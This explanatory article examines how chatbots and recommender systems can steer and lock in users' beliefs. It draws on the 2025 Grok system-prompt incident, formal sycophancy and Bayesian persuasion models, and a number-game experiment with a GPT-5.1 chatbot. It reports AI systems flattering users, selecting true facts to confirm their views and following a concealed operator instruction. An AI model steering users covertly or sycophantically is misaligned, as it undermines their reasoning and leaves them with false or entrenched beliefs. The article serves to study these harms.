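# How AI systems can steer and lock in a user's beliefs through control of information, framing and feedback

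## What it means to steer a belief and to lock it in

AI systems influence what people believe whenever people use them to learn about the world. A chatbot or a recommender system (software that picks the next post or video in a feed) selects some facts over others, puts them into words and responds to what the user says. Each of these steps can change the user's opinion. Research on this draws on formal models of reasoning, experiments with human participants and the philosophy of manipulation. It covers both changing a belief and locking in a belief so that it stops changing, two effects that are easy to confuse.

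One very public case began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions a chatbot receives before anything the user types. Grok then began answering questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service Max with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, echoing views that Musk often posts. *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus ... was 'unauthorized'* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck gave Grok a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's reply began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial."

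Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, which had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic" in breach of company policy. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out that the statement was vague about the culprit and the technical details. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review. It had already blamed an employee in February for instructing Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

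Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and done it badly, because chatbot replies normally vary and these made nearly identical points. A more careful edit might have escaped attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a subtler version that worries people, in which a chatbot gives slightly more emphasis to some sources or arguments than to others. The Grok episode is good evidence that one edit can change what a chatbot tells many people, but it is not evidence that users who asked about baseball changed their opinions of South Africa.

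### Selection, framing and feedback

Selection is control over which evidence reaches the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of discouraging someone from taking a flight by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. A travel assistant could do this without saying anything false.

Framing is control over the explanation or wording through which the user interprets the evidence. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a friend has cancelled dinner twice. The chatbot can attribute the cancellations to tiredness or to contempt, and the user's view of the friend will differ depending on which explanation it gives, even though the evidence is the same.

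Feedback means the signals a person receives after acting or stating a view, such as praise, agreement or correction. If a person who wants to open a café gets warm replies when they sound confident and flat ones when they bring up the rent, they will probably bring up the rent less often.

A fact-checker going through these conversations line by line might find nothing to correct. Grok's edit worked mainly through selection, since Grok raised the topic whether or not anyone had asked about it. The reply to Golbeck also used some framing, presenting farm attacks and an old anti-apartheid song as the evidence that "some" people cite.

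### What counts as manipulation

Much influence on belief is harmless, and people often seek it when they ask a question. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe rational persuasion as influence that has an open goal, supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. They describe manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot dialogues, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires or emotions. The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice, and researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *International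 AI Safety Report*.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition. They break the concept into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. One way to find such an incentive is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the system's reward. A recommender rewarded for engagement over many months has this incentive, because users with predictable habits are easier to keep engaged. Training may still never produce behaviour that exploits the incentive.

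A system has intent, as the term is used here, when observers can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. The term distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. It does not imply that the system is conscious or make its designers less responsible. Intent is hard to measure because the usual tests require access to the system's own model of the world, which nobody can read directly from a language model.

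Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. If they know about the influence, it is persuasion when they accept it and coercion when they don't. Harm means the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise. Judging harm requires guessing what they would have believed without the system, which is difficult because people's views change anyway.

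The axes help to separate manipulation from sycophancy and plain error. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or validate what the user already thinks. Plain error is a false statement that serves no purpose. The table applies the axes to both of these and to four other cases. Here, "operator" means whoever sets a system's instructions, training or sources.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harm |
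|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes the best case for a view at the user's request | Possibly | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A chatbot gets a date wrong | No | No | Nothing to conceal | Sometimes |
| A chatbot agrees with whatever the user thinks | Yes, if training rewarded approval | Unclear | Often | Depends on the belief |
| A form makes people organ donors unless they decline | Yes | Yes, the designers' | Largely | Arguably none |
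| A tutoring system orders maths exercises to change what students believe | Yes | Yes | Partly | None; students learn |
| A chatbot follows a concealed instruction to favour a policy | The operator's | The operator's | Yes | Disputed |

Whether sycophancy counts as steering can depend on whether it is judged by incentives or by intent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that validates whatever the user has just said but has no goal of convincing them of anything, so any drift toward a false belief is a by-product. Covertness also varies from user to user. Some people who notice the flattery grow sceptical, while others accept it; one described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

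The organ-donor form relies on inertia, but most people would say it does good. Akbulut and colleagues handle such cases by distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the bypassing of someone's reasoning, which in their view manipulation always involves. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's belief or behaviour changes in a way that harms them. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that covertly nudged people toward a harmless belief would therefore count as manipulative for Akbulut and colleagues but fall outside Article 5.

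A definition that rests on incentive and intent alone would include the maths tutor, whose whole purpose is to change what students believe. The Grok case shows that covertness also needs a more precise definition, because readers could see the claim about South Africa but not the instruction behind it. Carroll and colleagues note that a person may be unaware of a system's decision procedure, its training or even its presence, and they leave open which kind of ignorance matters.

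Epistemic manipulation can be defined as covertly steering a person's beliefs toward an end that the person does not know of or would not endorse. Covertness matters most in this definition. The maths tutor does not manipulate students, because they know the end and want it. A chatbot that steers users under a concealed instruction does, even if everything it says is true. Sycophancy is a borderline case that depends on what the user knows about how developers trained the system. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The definition leaves open whether manipulation harms the person.

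### How far evidence should move a belief

Formal models of belief use Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim are the same as a probability of 75%. The rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

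Suppose a person is undecided about whether a vaccine is safe, so their odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. Each report is favourable with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous, the values Chandra and colleagues use in their simulations. One favourable report multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the person's confidence that the vaccine is safe to 60%. An unfavourable report after that multiplies the odds by 2/3 and returns their confidence to 50%.

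If ten reports come out, six favourable and four unfavourable, a person who reads all ten ends up with odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69% confidence, that the vaccine is safe. A person who receives only the four unfavourable reports and assumes they are a fair sample ends up about 16% confident, even though all four reports are true and the person multiplied the odds correctly.

Each channel affects a different part of the rule. Selection determines which ratios go into the product. Framing changes their size. If the person becomes convinced that the manufacturer paid the researchers behind favourable studies, the ratio for such a study shrinks from 1.5 toward 1, and at 1 the study has no effect on the belief. Feedback can act as false evidence when the person counts a chatbot's agreement as an independent report, although it only repeats their own opinion. It also affects which questions they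 ask next.

### Three tests of lock-in

High confidence alone is not lock-in. Twelve favourable reports in a row would take the undecided person past 99%, and twelve unfavourable ones would bring them back to even. Someone who would make that return journey may be badly wrong, but other people can still correct them. Three tests show whether that has stopped being so:

1. Does the belief persist when the influence stops?
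2. Does it resist contrary evidence?
3. Has the person stopped meeting such evidence?

A belief is locked in if it both persists and resists change. It is also locked in if the user no longer encounters contrary evidence, because then nothing reaches them that could change it.

Testing whether a belief persists requires measuring it after the influence has ended. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who keep a belief because an AI system continues to affirm it. Such a belief can look firm while the conversations continue and may fade once they stop.

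Resistance means that contrary evidence changes the person's belief much less than it should. In terms of Bayes' rule, they assign a likelihood ratio close to 1 to reports they would once have taken seriously. Gaslighting is an old tactic that promotes this resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists it as making someone doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. A person in that position may read a contrary report and then ask the manipulator how to interpret it.

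The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) distinguishes between never encountering evidence and resisting it. In an epistemic bubble, other relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, somebody has discredited those voices, and members distrust all outside sources. Supplying the missing evidence may be enough to burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may change nothing until members trust its source again.

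Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, adapts an example showing that lock-in depends little on where a belief came from. Claire grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Although no AI system gave her the belief, AI can make it harder to give up. A propagandist can use AI to profile and target her, her feed can fill with people who agree with her, and a system can show her that skin colour correlates with success in her society without explaining why. Steering also happens without lock-in, as when a chatbot changes someone's mind and the change is gone in a month. An experiment that shows a shift in belief therefore can't establish lock-in without the three tests.

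Lock-in can also describe a whole population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use the word for a state in which a set of ideas becomes persistently dominant while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. This differs from individual lock-in, because one person can lock in to a belief in a society full of dissenters, and a population can lock in even if each member would listen to the other side, when nobody is left to argue it. Qiu and colleagues track population lock-in through the diversity of views in a group, but diversity also falls when everyone learns something true, so a drop is not always a sign of lock-in. A population can also lock in without everyone adopting the same ideas. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, a review by thirty researchers, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback loops between people and AI systems already make ideas more uniform and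 could also split people into separate groups.

### Where researchers disagree

There are four main positions on how far this power goes. Chandra and colleagues hold that a chatbot can lead even an ideally rational user into a false belief using only true facts. Qiu and colleagues are among those who think beliefs can lock in without anyone intending it, including through the sycophancy that training on human approval tends to produce. Others see the main danger in an operator with an agenda who has the same access to the prompt as the employee at xAI but is more careful. Velez and colleagues conclude from an eight-week field experiment that covert steering is weak in everyday use because opportunities for it are rare.

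A person could consistently hold more than one of these views, but they differ on three questions. The first is whether users notice the steering. Grok's users noticed it the same day, and an operator who expects exposure has a reason to hold back. But two of the users whose cases Chandra and colleagues discuss came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, and still continued to spiral into delusion.

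Changed beliefs may not last. An operator who wants to sway a vote needs the effect to last until polling day, which is much less than lock-in requires. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure the influence. Outside researchers usually need a company's permission to study the effects of its live systems, and Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely give it, since the findings might damage their reputation.

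## The case that selected evidence misleads even a careful reasoner

Selected evidence can lead someone to believe a falsehood even if they multiply the odds correctly, as the example of the ten vaccine reports showed. Careless reasoning, the usual explanation for false beliefs, is therefore not the only one. Economists worked out one version of this argument years before people began asking language models for advice. In their version, the person being persuaded knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

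### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially see a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert) and must by law report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

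With no investigation, the judge always acquits, since the 30% chance of guilt is less than half. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant, but for an innocent one returns "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. All 30 get a "guilty" result, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge convicts all 60, half of whom are guilty. The other 40 defendants are innocent and go free.

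The judge is right to think there is a 50% chance of guilt after a "guilty" result. Bayes' rule requires that the judge's belief, averaged over the possible results, equal the belief the judge started with: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint on how the prosecutor can distribute the judge's beliefs. The prosecutor does best by bringing the judge's belief exactly to the threshold for conviction as often as possible.

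So the prosecutor controls a decision without creating a false belief. The judge is no worse off on average, because acquitting everybody would have been right in 70 cases out of 100, and the verdicts after the investigation are also right in 70 (40 acquittals and 30 convictions). Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if real-world persuasion systematically harms the people being persuaded, limited rationality may be the reason.

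A person may also be misled because they are wrong about the sender. Suppose the judge thinks the investigation wrongly incriminates only one innocent person in ten. A "guilty" result leaves the judge 81% sure of guilt, although half the defendants who get that result are innocent. The judge's average belief in guilt rises from 30% to about 49%, which could not happen if the judge understood the investigation's design.

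### A conversation with a flatterer

Chandra and colleagues study this kind of mistake in a model of a person talking to a chatbot. A naive user takes the chatbot to be impartial. An informed user allows for its bias when updating. Both follow Bayes' rule perfectly. The question is whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and the user begins at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that opinion in 70% of rounds.
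2. The chatbot privately sees two new facts, such as a study and a news story. Each is favourable to vaccines with probability 3/5 (2/5 if vaccines were dangerous), as in the earlier example.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report will most increase the user's belief in the opinion they have just voiced.
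4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that the chatbot flatters the user in a given round. Chandra and colleagues varied it from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. They chose these values arbitrarily but report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them.

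They also varied what the chatbot could report. An inventing chatbot can make up a fact that suits the user, while a factual one must choose between two true facts. With two kinds of user, that gives four conditions.

| User | Chatbot | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Inventing | Rise from almost none to half of all conversations as sycophancy goes from 0 to 100% |
| Naive | Factual | Fewer, but still above the impartial baseline when the chatbot flatters in only 10% of rounds |
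| Informed | Inventing | Roughly 1.5% or less; above the baseline at sycophancy rates of 10% to 50%, then falling |
| Informed | Factual | Roughly 1.5% or less; above the baseline from 20% sycophancy, and rising with it |

In the worst case, a naive user talks to a chatbot that always flatters them and makes things up. The user ends up convinced of one view or the other depending on the opinions they happened to voice early on, regardless of the facts about vaccines. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran this condition with 50 rounds instead of 100 and got much the same result, with spirals in 44.5% of conversations at a sycophancy rate of 80% and 50.6% at 100%.

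To test whether a chatbot that invents facts does harm simply because it says false things, Chandra and colleagues also simulated one that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It too sent some naive users into spirals, but fewer than the flattering version did at every rate above zero, because random falsehoods partly cancel out while flattering ones add up in the direction the user already leans.

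The informed user doesn't know how often the chatbot flatters. They start by treating every rate as equally likely, then use the replies to work out the rate and the truth about vaccines together. This helps a lot, and in Konigsberg's shorter conversations the informed user spiralled less than 0.2% of the time.

The factual chatbot misleads informed users more often than the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because flattery is harder to detect when every reply is true. An undecided user voices each opinion half the time, so an impartial chatbot agrees with them in 50% of rounds. A chatbot that always flatters agrees in 100% of rounds if it can invent facts, but in only 74% if it must stick to true ones, which is closer to the impartial rate.

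A user whose chatbot always agrees with them soon concludes that it is worthless as a source and returns to 50% confidence. If it agrees in only three rounds out of four, the user could attribute the agreement to chance.

An informed user can still learn from the factual chatbot's replies. Suppose the user knows that the chatbot always flatters but never invents facts. When they say they fear vaccines are dangerous, an unfavourable fact should multiply the odds of danger by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5. A favourable fact, which the chatbot reports only when it has nothing else, should divide the odds by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. A user who makes these corrections will usually reach the truth, but because their belief keeps changing, an unlucky run of facts can still move it in the wrong direction. If the chatbot always flatters and also invents facts, the correct multiplier is 1, so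 its replies do not change the informed user's belief.

If a user's picture of the chatbot is right, the chatbot faces the same constraint as the prosecutor. Whatever the chatbot does, a user who starts at even odds can then reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates they thought possible. The informed user's spirals are about that rare. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a fair point about public health, but the claim that selection defeats careful reasoners rests mainly on the naive user, who handles evidence perfectly but is wrong about where it comes from.

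### Where the balance tips

The figures in this part are for a naive user and a factual chatbot. They are a new calculation from the model's parameters, and Chandra and colleagues did not publish them.

Suppose the user says, wrongly, that vaccines are dangerous. Each of the two facts is favourable to vaccines with probability 0.6, so both are favourable in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, at least one fact is unfavourable, and a flattering chatbot can truthfully report it. An impartial chatbot reports an unfavourable fact in only 40% of rounds. As before, each fact moves the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 in one direction or the other.

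Flattery also works in favour of the truth. When the user says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot can confirm it in 84% of rounds and has to report an unfavourable fact in only 16%. If *q* is the user's belief in the falsehood, and the chatbot always flatters, then:

chance of a step toward the falsehood = 0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*

This passes one half when *q* is about 71%. On average, the user's belief drifts toward the truth when *q* is below that point and toward the falsehood when it is above. Three unfavourable facts in a row are enough to move an undecided user to 77%, past the tipping point.

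For an undecided user (*q* = 50%), the formula gives 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot, so the first flattering reply is no more misleading on average than an honest one. The harm comes from the feedback loop that follows, in which a few unfavourable facts turn up by chance, the user voices the fear more often, and the chatbot finds more facts to support it. If the conversation could go on indefinitely, an undecided user would have about a 15% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with less than 1% with an impartial chatbot. For a user who starts at 77%, the chance is about 57%.

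The tipping point rises as the chatbot flatters less often, from about 80% when it flatters in 70% of rounds to about 92% when it flatters in half of them. If it flatters in fewer than about 42% of rounds, there is no tipping point. Even a user who is almost certain of the falsehood then drifts back toward the truth on average, and spirals happen only by chance. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that leading models flatter 50% to 70% of the time, based on tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. Those tests used medical and mathematical questions, so they are a loose guide to how often a chatbot flatters someone worried about vaccines.

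These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the chatbot has only two facts to choose from. If it had ten, it could truthfully confirm the false belief in 99.4% of rounds, and keeping it factual would barely protect a naive user. A chatbot that can search the web has many more than ten. The second is that users voice opinions in proportion to their belief. If they always voiced whichever view they thought more likely, the tipping point for an always-flattering chatbot would fall from 71% to 50%.

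### Certainty without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a problem of sampling. A person has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and holds a belief *p*(*h*|*d*₀) about each hypothesis *h* that might explain it. They draw one hypothesis, *h*\*, in proportion to that belief and tell the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore the guess and supply an example, *d*₁, from the real world. A sycophantic one supplies an example from *p*(*d*|*h*\*), that is, from the world as it would be if the guess were right. The person takes the example as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

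*p*(*h*|*d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁|*h*) *p*(*h*|*d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁|*h*′) *p*(*h*′|*d*₀)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h*′. To find the average new belief, multiply this by the probability that the chatbot supplies each example and add up over the examples. The probability of an example is Σ *p*(*d*₁|*h*\*) *p*(*h*\*|*d*₀), summed over the guesses the person might have made. That is the same quantity as the denominator, so the two cancel. What remains is *p*(*d*₁|*h*) *p*(*h*|*d*₀) added up over all examples, which is just *p*(*h*|*d*₀). On average, the person believes exactly what they believed before.

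This happens because the person offers each guess in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so the chatbot's examples appear about as often as the person already expected. The truth doesn't affect how often each example appears, so a longer conversation doesn't bring the average belief any closer to it.

Suppose 100 people each give hypothesis A a probability of 70% and hypothesis B 30%. About 70 of them guess A, receive example after example that fits A, and become nearly certain of it. The other 30 or so become nearly certain of B. The average belief in A is still 70%, but hardly anyone is in doubt, and this happens whichever hypothesis is true. The even split that Chandra and colleagues found with the chatbot that always flatters and makes things up is the same result for people who start at 50%.

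### The number game

To see whether people behave this way, Batista and Griffiths adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They recruited 557 people online and asked them to work out the rule behind a series of three-number sequences, the first of which was 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences.

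The researchers instructed the chatbot to give one group sequences that fitted each participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "numbers that go up by two", and another group sequences that broke the guess but obeyed the real rule, such as 2-8-14. A third group got even numbers from a preset random list, and a fourth used the default chatbot, which had no instructions on how to choose sequences.

| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
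|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

Confirming sequences made people more confident, and disconfirming ones made them less confident. This was true even of participants who never found the rule. Every sequence in the confirming group obeyed the real rule, so the chatbot raised people's confidence in wrong answers without showing them a false example.

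The results for discovery are weaker. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the gap between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant (p = .143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = .043). It did not differ significantly from the confirming one in either discovery (p = .686) or confidence (p = .159). Batista and Griffiths call the default and confirming chatbots equivalent, but for discovery they counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the default chatbot's success rate.

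The big difference in success rates is between random sequences (29.5%) and the default chatbot (5.9%, p < .001). Uneven dropout probably explains little of it. In the random group, 16.1% of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, but counting a loss of that size as failures would only lower the 29.5% to about 25%. Examples chosen without regard to people's guesses helped them, while contradicting them did not clearly help. This fits the sampling account, in which the problem arises when the evidence depends on what the user has said.

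The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes and had no stake in the answer. Batista and Griffiths note that deep-seated political or social beliefs may be harder to shift, or easier if chatbots take more care not to offend. The experiment is evidence of steering, but it did not test for lock-in because nobody measured the participants' confidence again later.

### When other evidence gets in

In all of these set-ups, one source supplies everything the person learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that the prosecutor must fully control what information comes out, and that even a little more information after a "guilty" result would benefit the judge. Suppose a witness then comes forward whose testimony is correct 60% of the time. The judge was indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" result, so the testimony decides each of those cases. Convictions fall from 60 in 100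 to 30, and correct verdicts rise from 70 to 76. A prosecutor who expected the witness would design a different investigation, but would be more constrained.

In the vaccine model, suppose that the naive user also reads one fact from an impartial source after each reply from an always-flattering factual chatbot. By the same arithmetic as before, the tipping point rises from 71% to about 92%. With three outside facts for every two replies, the tipping point disappears, and even a convinced user drifts back toward the truth on average. Offsetting a chatbot that invents facts takes more than five outside facts per reply, and offsetting a factual chatbot with ten facts to choose from takes nearly as many. These figures assume that the user trusts the outside source as much as the chatbot.

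*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model from physics, which represents a belief as a ball rolling on a landscape. The strength of the feedback is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. When feedback is weak, the landscape has one valley and the ball settles near doubt. Above a critical strength there are two valleys, one for the delusion and one for the truth, and stronger feedback deepens both. Weak contrary evidence then pushes the ball only a little way up the side, while strong and authentic evidence can push it over the ridge. This comes closer to lock-in than the vaccine model does, because the belief resists evidence, but the researchers built that resistance into the equations and did not measure it in people.

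Their model also gives a reason to be careful about citations. When a chatbot's sources are authentic and independent of the user's view, giving them more weight makes the user more likely to escape. But when the chatbot picks true facts to suit the user, those facts act as additional feedback, and giving them more weight makes escape less likely. Ghosh and colleagues therefore advise users to verify the sources. They also suggest starting several separate conversations from a position of doubt, leaning slightly one way and then the other, to see whether the chatbot produces conflicting evidence. In an everyday example from Batista and Griffiths, a chatbot is likely to agree both with someone who asks whether films are getting longer and with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

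Other people are another possible check. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the same researchers, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, place users in a social network where both friends and a chatbot influence each person.

Without intervention, the simulated network keeps the false belief, but a few well-connected "teachers" can correct it. This is easy in the model because the teachers move steadily toward the truth and ignore their neighbors' beliefs.

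Friends who know no more than the user help much less. Konigsberg adds a second person to the vaccine model, whose only source is ten rounds of conversation with the user afterwards. If the user is naive and the chatbot always flatters and invents, this friend ends up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial. Keeping the chatbot factual cuts this loss by about 85%. With an informed user the loss is still 9.8 points, which Konigsberg attributes to moderate-sounding people passing on a hidden bias.

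A simpler explanation is that informed users have little to pass on. They work out that the chatbot is unreliable and their belief stays near 50%, while half of naive users end up right and half wrong, so the average belief in the two groups is about the same. The informed user's friend misses what an impartial chatbot would have taught them both, but doesn't pick up a delusion. When the user was informed and the chatbot was also factual, Konigsberg could not distinguish the effect on the friend from zero.

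How real users look for outside evidence affects whether it corrects their beliefs. In Wason's original game, people could propose their own sequences, and they overwhelmingly proposed ones that fitted their guess. Leung and Urminsky, whose research Batista and Griffiths describe, found the same habit in online searches. People who suspect that caffeine is harmful search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and the search engine returns matching results. They don't recognise that their query was biased, so they may treat the results as an independent check on what the chatbot told them.

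## The case that framing decides what the evidence means

In the vaccine model, the naive user already has a fixed idea of how much each report should count, but people often don't. They may know all the relevant facts about a company, an illness or a friend and still need help working out what those facts mean. Whoever supplies the explanation can change their conclusion without hiding or inventing any fact.

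In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam turned this idea into a formal model. One of their examples is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In the example, the entrepreneur's true success rate has never changed, so the full record implies a 57% chance that the sixth company will succeed. An adviser who wants the investor to back it says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Counting only those three raises the estimate to 80%.

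The adviser's story is false, but it fits the record better. This exact sequence had a 1.7% chance if the success rate was constant and an 8.3% chance if the rate changed after the second company. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever explanation makes the known facts more probable. The investor compares the two stories correctly but doesn't account for the adviser having chosen his or her story after seeing the record.

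### How far an explanation can move a belief

An explanation, in this model, states how probable the known facts would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Its fit is the average of those two probabilities, weighted by the person's prior belief in the claim. Someone who adopts the explanation then applies Bayes' rule:

new belief = prior belief × probability of the facts if the claim is true / fit of the new explanation

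The probability in the middle can't be more than 1. The fit can't be lower than that of the person's current explanation, because they would then reject the new one. It follows that:

highest possible belief = prior belief / fit of the current explanation

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove that a persuader can lead a person to any belief within this limit if that person is willing to consider every possible explanation.

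The judge from the earlier example sees a 30% chance of guilt, and everyone now knows that the defendant left town after the crime. The judge thinks a guilty person and an innocent one would each have done this with probability 0.5. That explanation has a fit of 0.5, so the limit is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The prosecutor can reach it by arguing that a guilty person would certainly have left, while an innocent one would have left with probability 2/7. This explanation also has a fit of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, and ties go to the persuader in this model, so the judge becomes 60% sure of guilt and convicts. Arguing that only a guilty person would leave town would fail, because that explanation has a fit of just 0.3.

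If the defendant had stayed, the prosecutor could have argued that a guilty person would stay to avoid suspicion, and the judge would again have reached 60%. This prosecutor wins all 100 cases, although 70 of the defendants are innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who could choose the evidence but not its interpretation, won 60. The example of the prosecutor who wins every case is new, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam make the general point that a person who adopts the best-fitting story can end up worse off on average.

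The limit on how far an explanation can raise a belief increases as ambiguous facts accumulate. Suppose a user thinks there is a 3% chance that a friend despises them, and that the friend's latest message had a probability of one half whatever the friend feels. An explanation of that one message can raise the 3% to 6% at most. After five such messages, the user's own explanation gives them a combined probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and a new explanation can raise the 3% to as much as 96%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this result. With enough ambiguous facts, a persuader can produce any belief that the clear facts haven't ruled out, while enough clear facts make persuasion impossible.

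### Shutting out rival explanations

The same limit can protect a belief. If a person's current explanation has a fit of 0.95, no rival explanation can raise a 30% belief above 0.3 / 0.95, or about 32%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam derived the limit, but the idea that an AI system could entrench a belief by supplying a near-perfect explanation first is an inference. One extension of their model makes it plausible, because in that extension later explanations have to beat the persuader's first one.

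However, an explanation that fits this well can hardly have changed the person's mind, because facts that were almost bound to happen carry little information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that an explanation which doubles a belief can have a fit of at most 0.5. The defence could therefore still persuade the judge who went from 30% to 60%, by replying that only an innocent person would have left town so openly. That explanation has a fit of 0.7 and would bring the judge's belief in guilt down to zero.

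People who are nearly convinced already are more at risk of entrenchment through fit. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim can become certain of it through an explanation with a fit of 0.9. A rival explanation could then raise their doubt to only about 11%. A chatbot that explains each new fact in line with what the user already thinks would harden the user's beliefs in this way.

Large changes in belief can also stick if the person remembers the conclusion and stops going back to the evidence. In another extension, Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a jury that initially leans toward acquittal and hears the prosecutor first. The prosecutor may be able to frame the evidence so persuasively that the jury favours conviction and no reframing by the defence can win it back. They suggest this depends on whether the jury has had time to absorb the prosecutor's argument.

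A persuader can supply explanations before the evidence is available. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who offers several interpretations without knowing what the other person will observe. A chatbot might tell a user who is suspicious of a friend that an apology would show a guilty conscience and that silence would show contempt. The user would take either response as confirmation, so contrary evidence would do little to change the belief.

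### Advisers and investors

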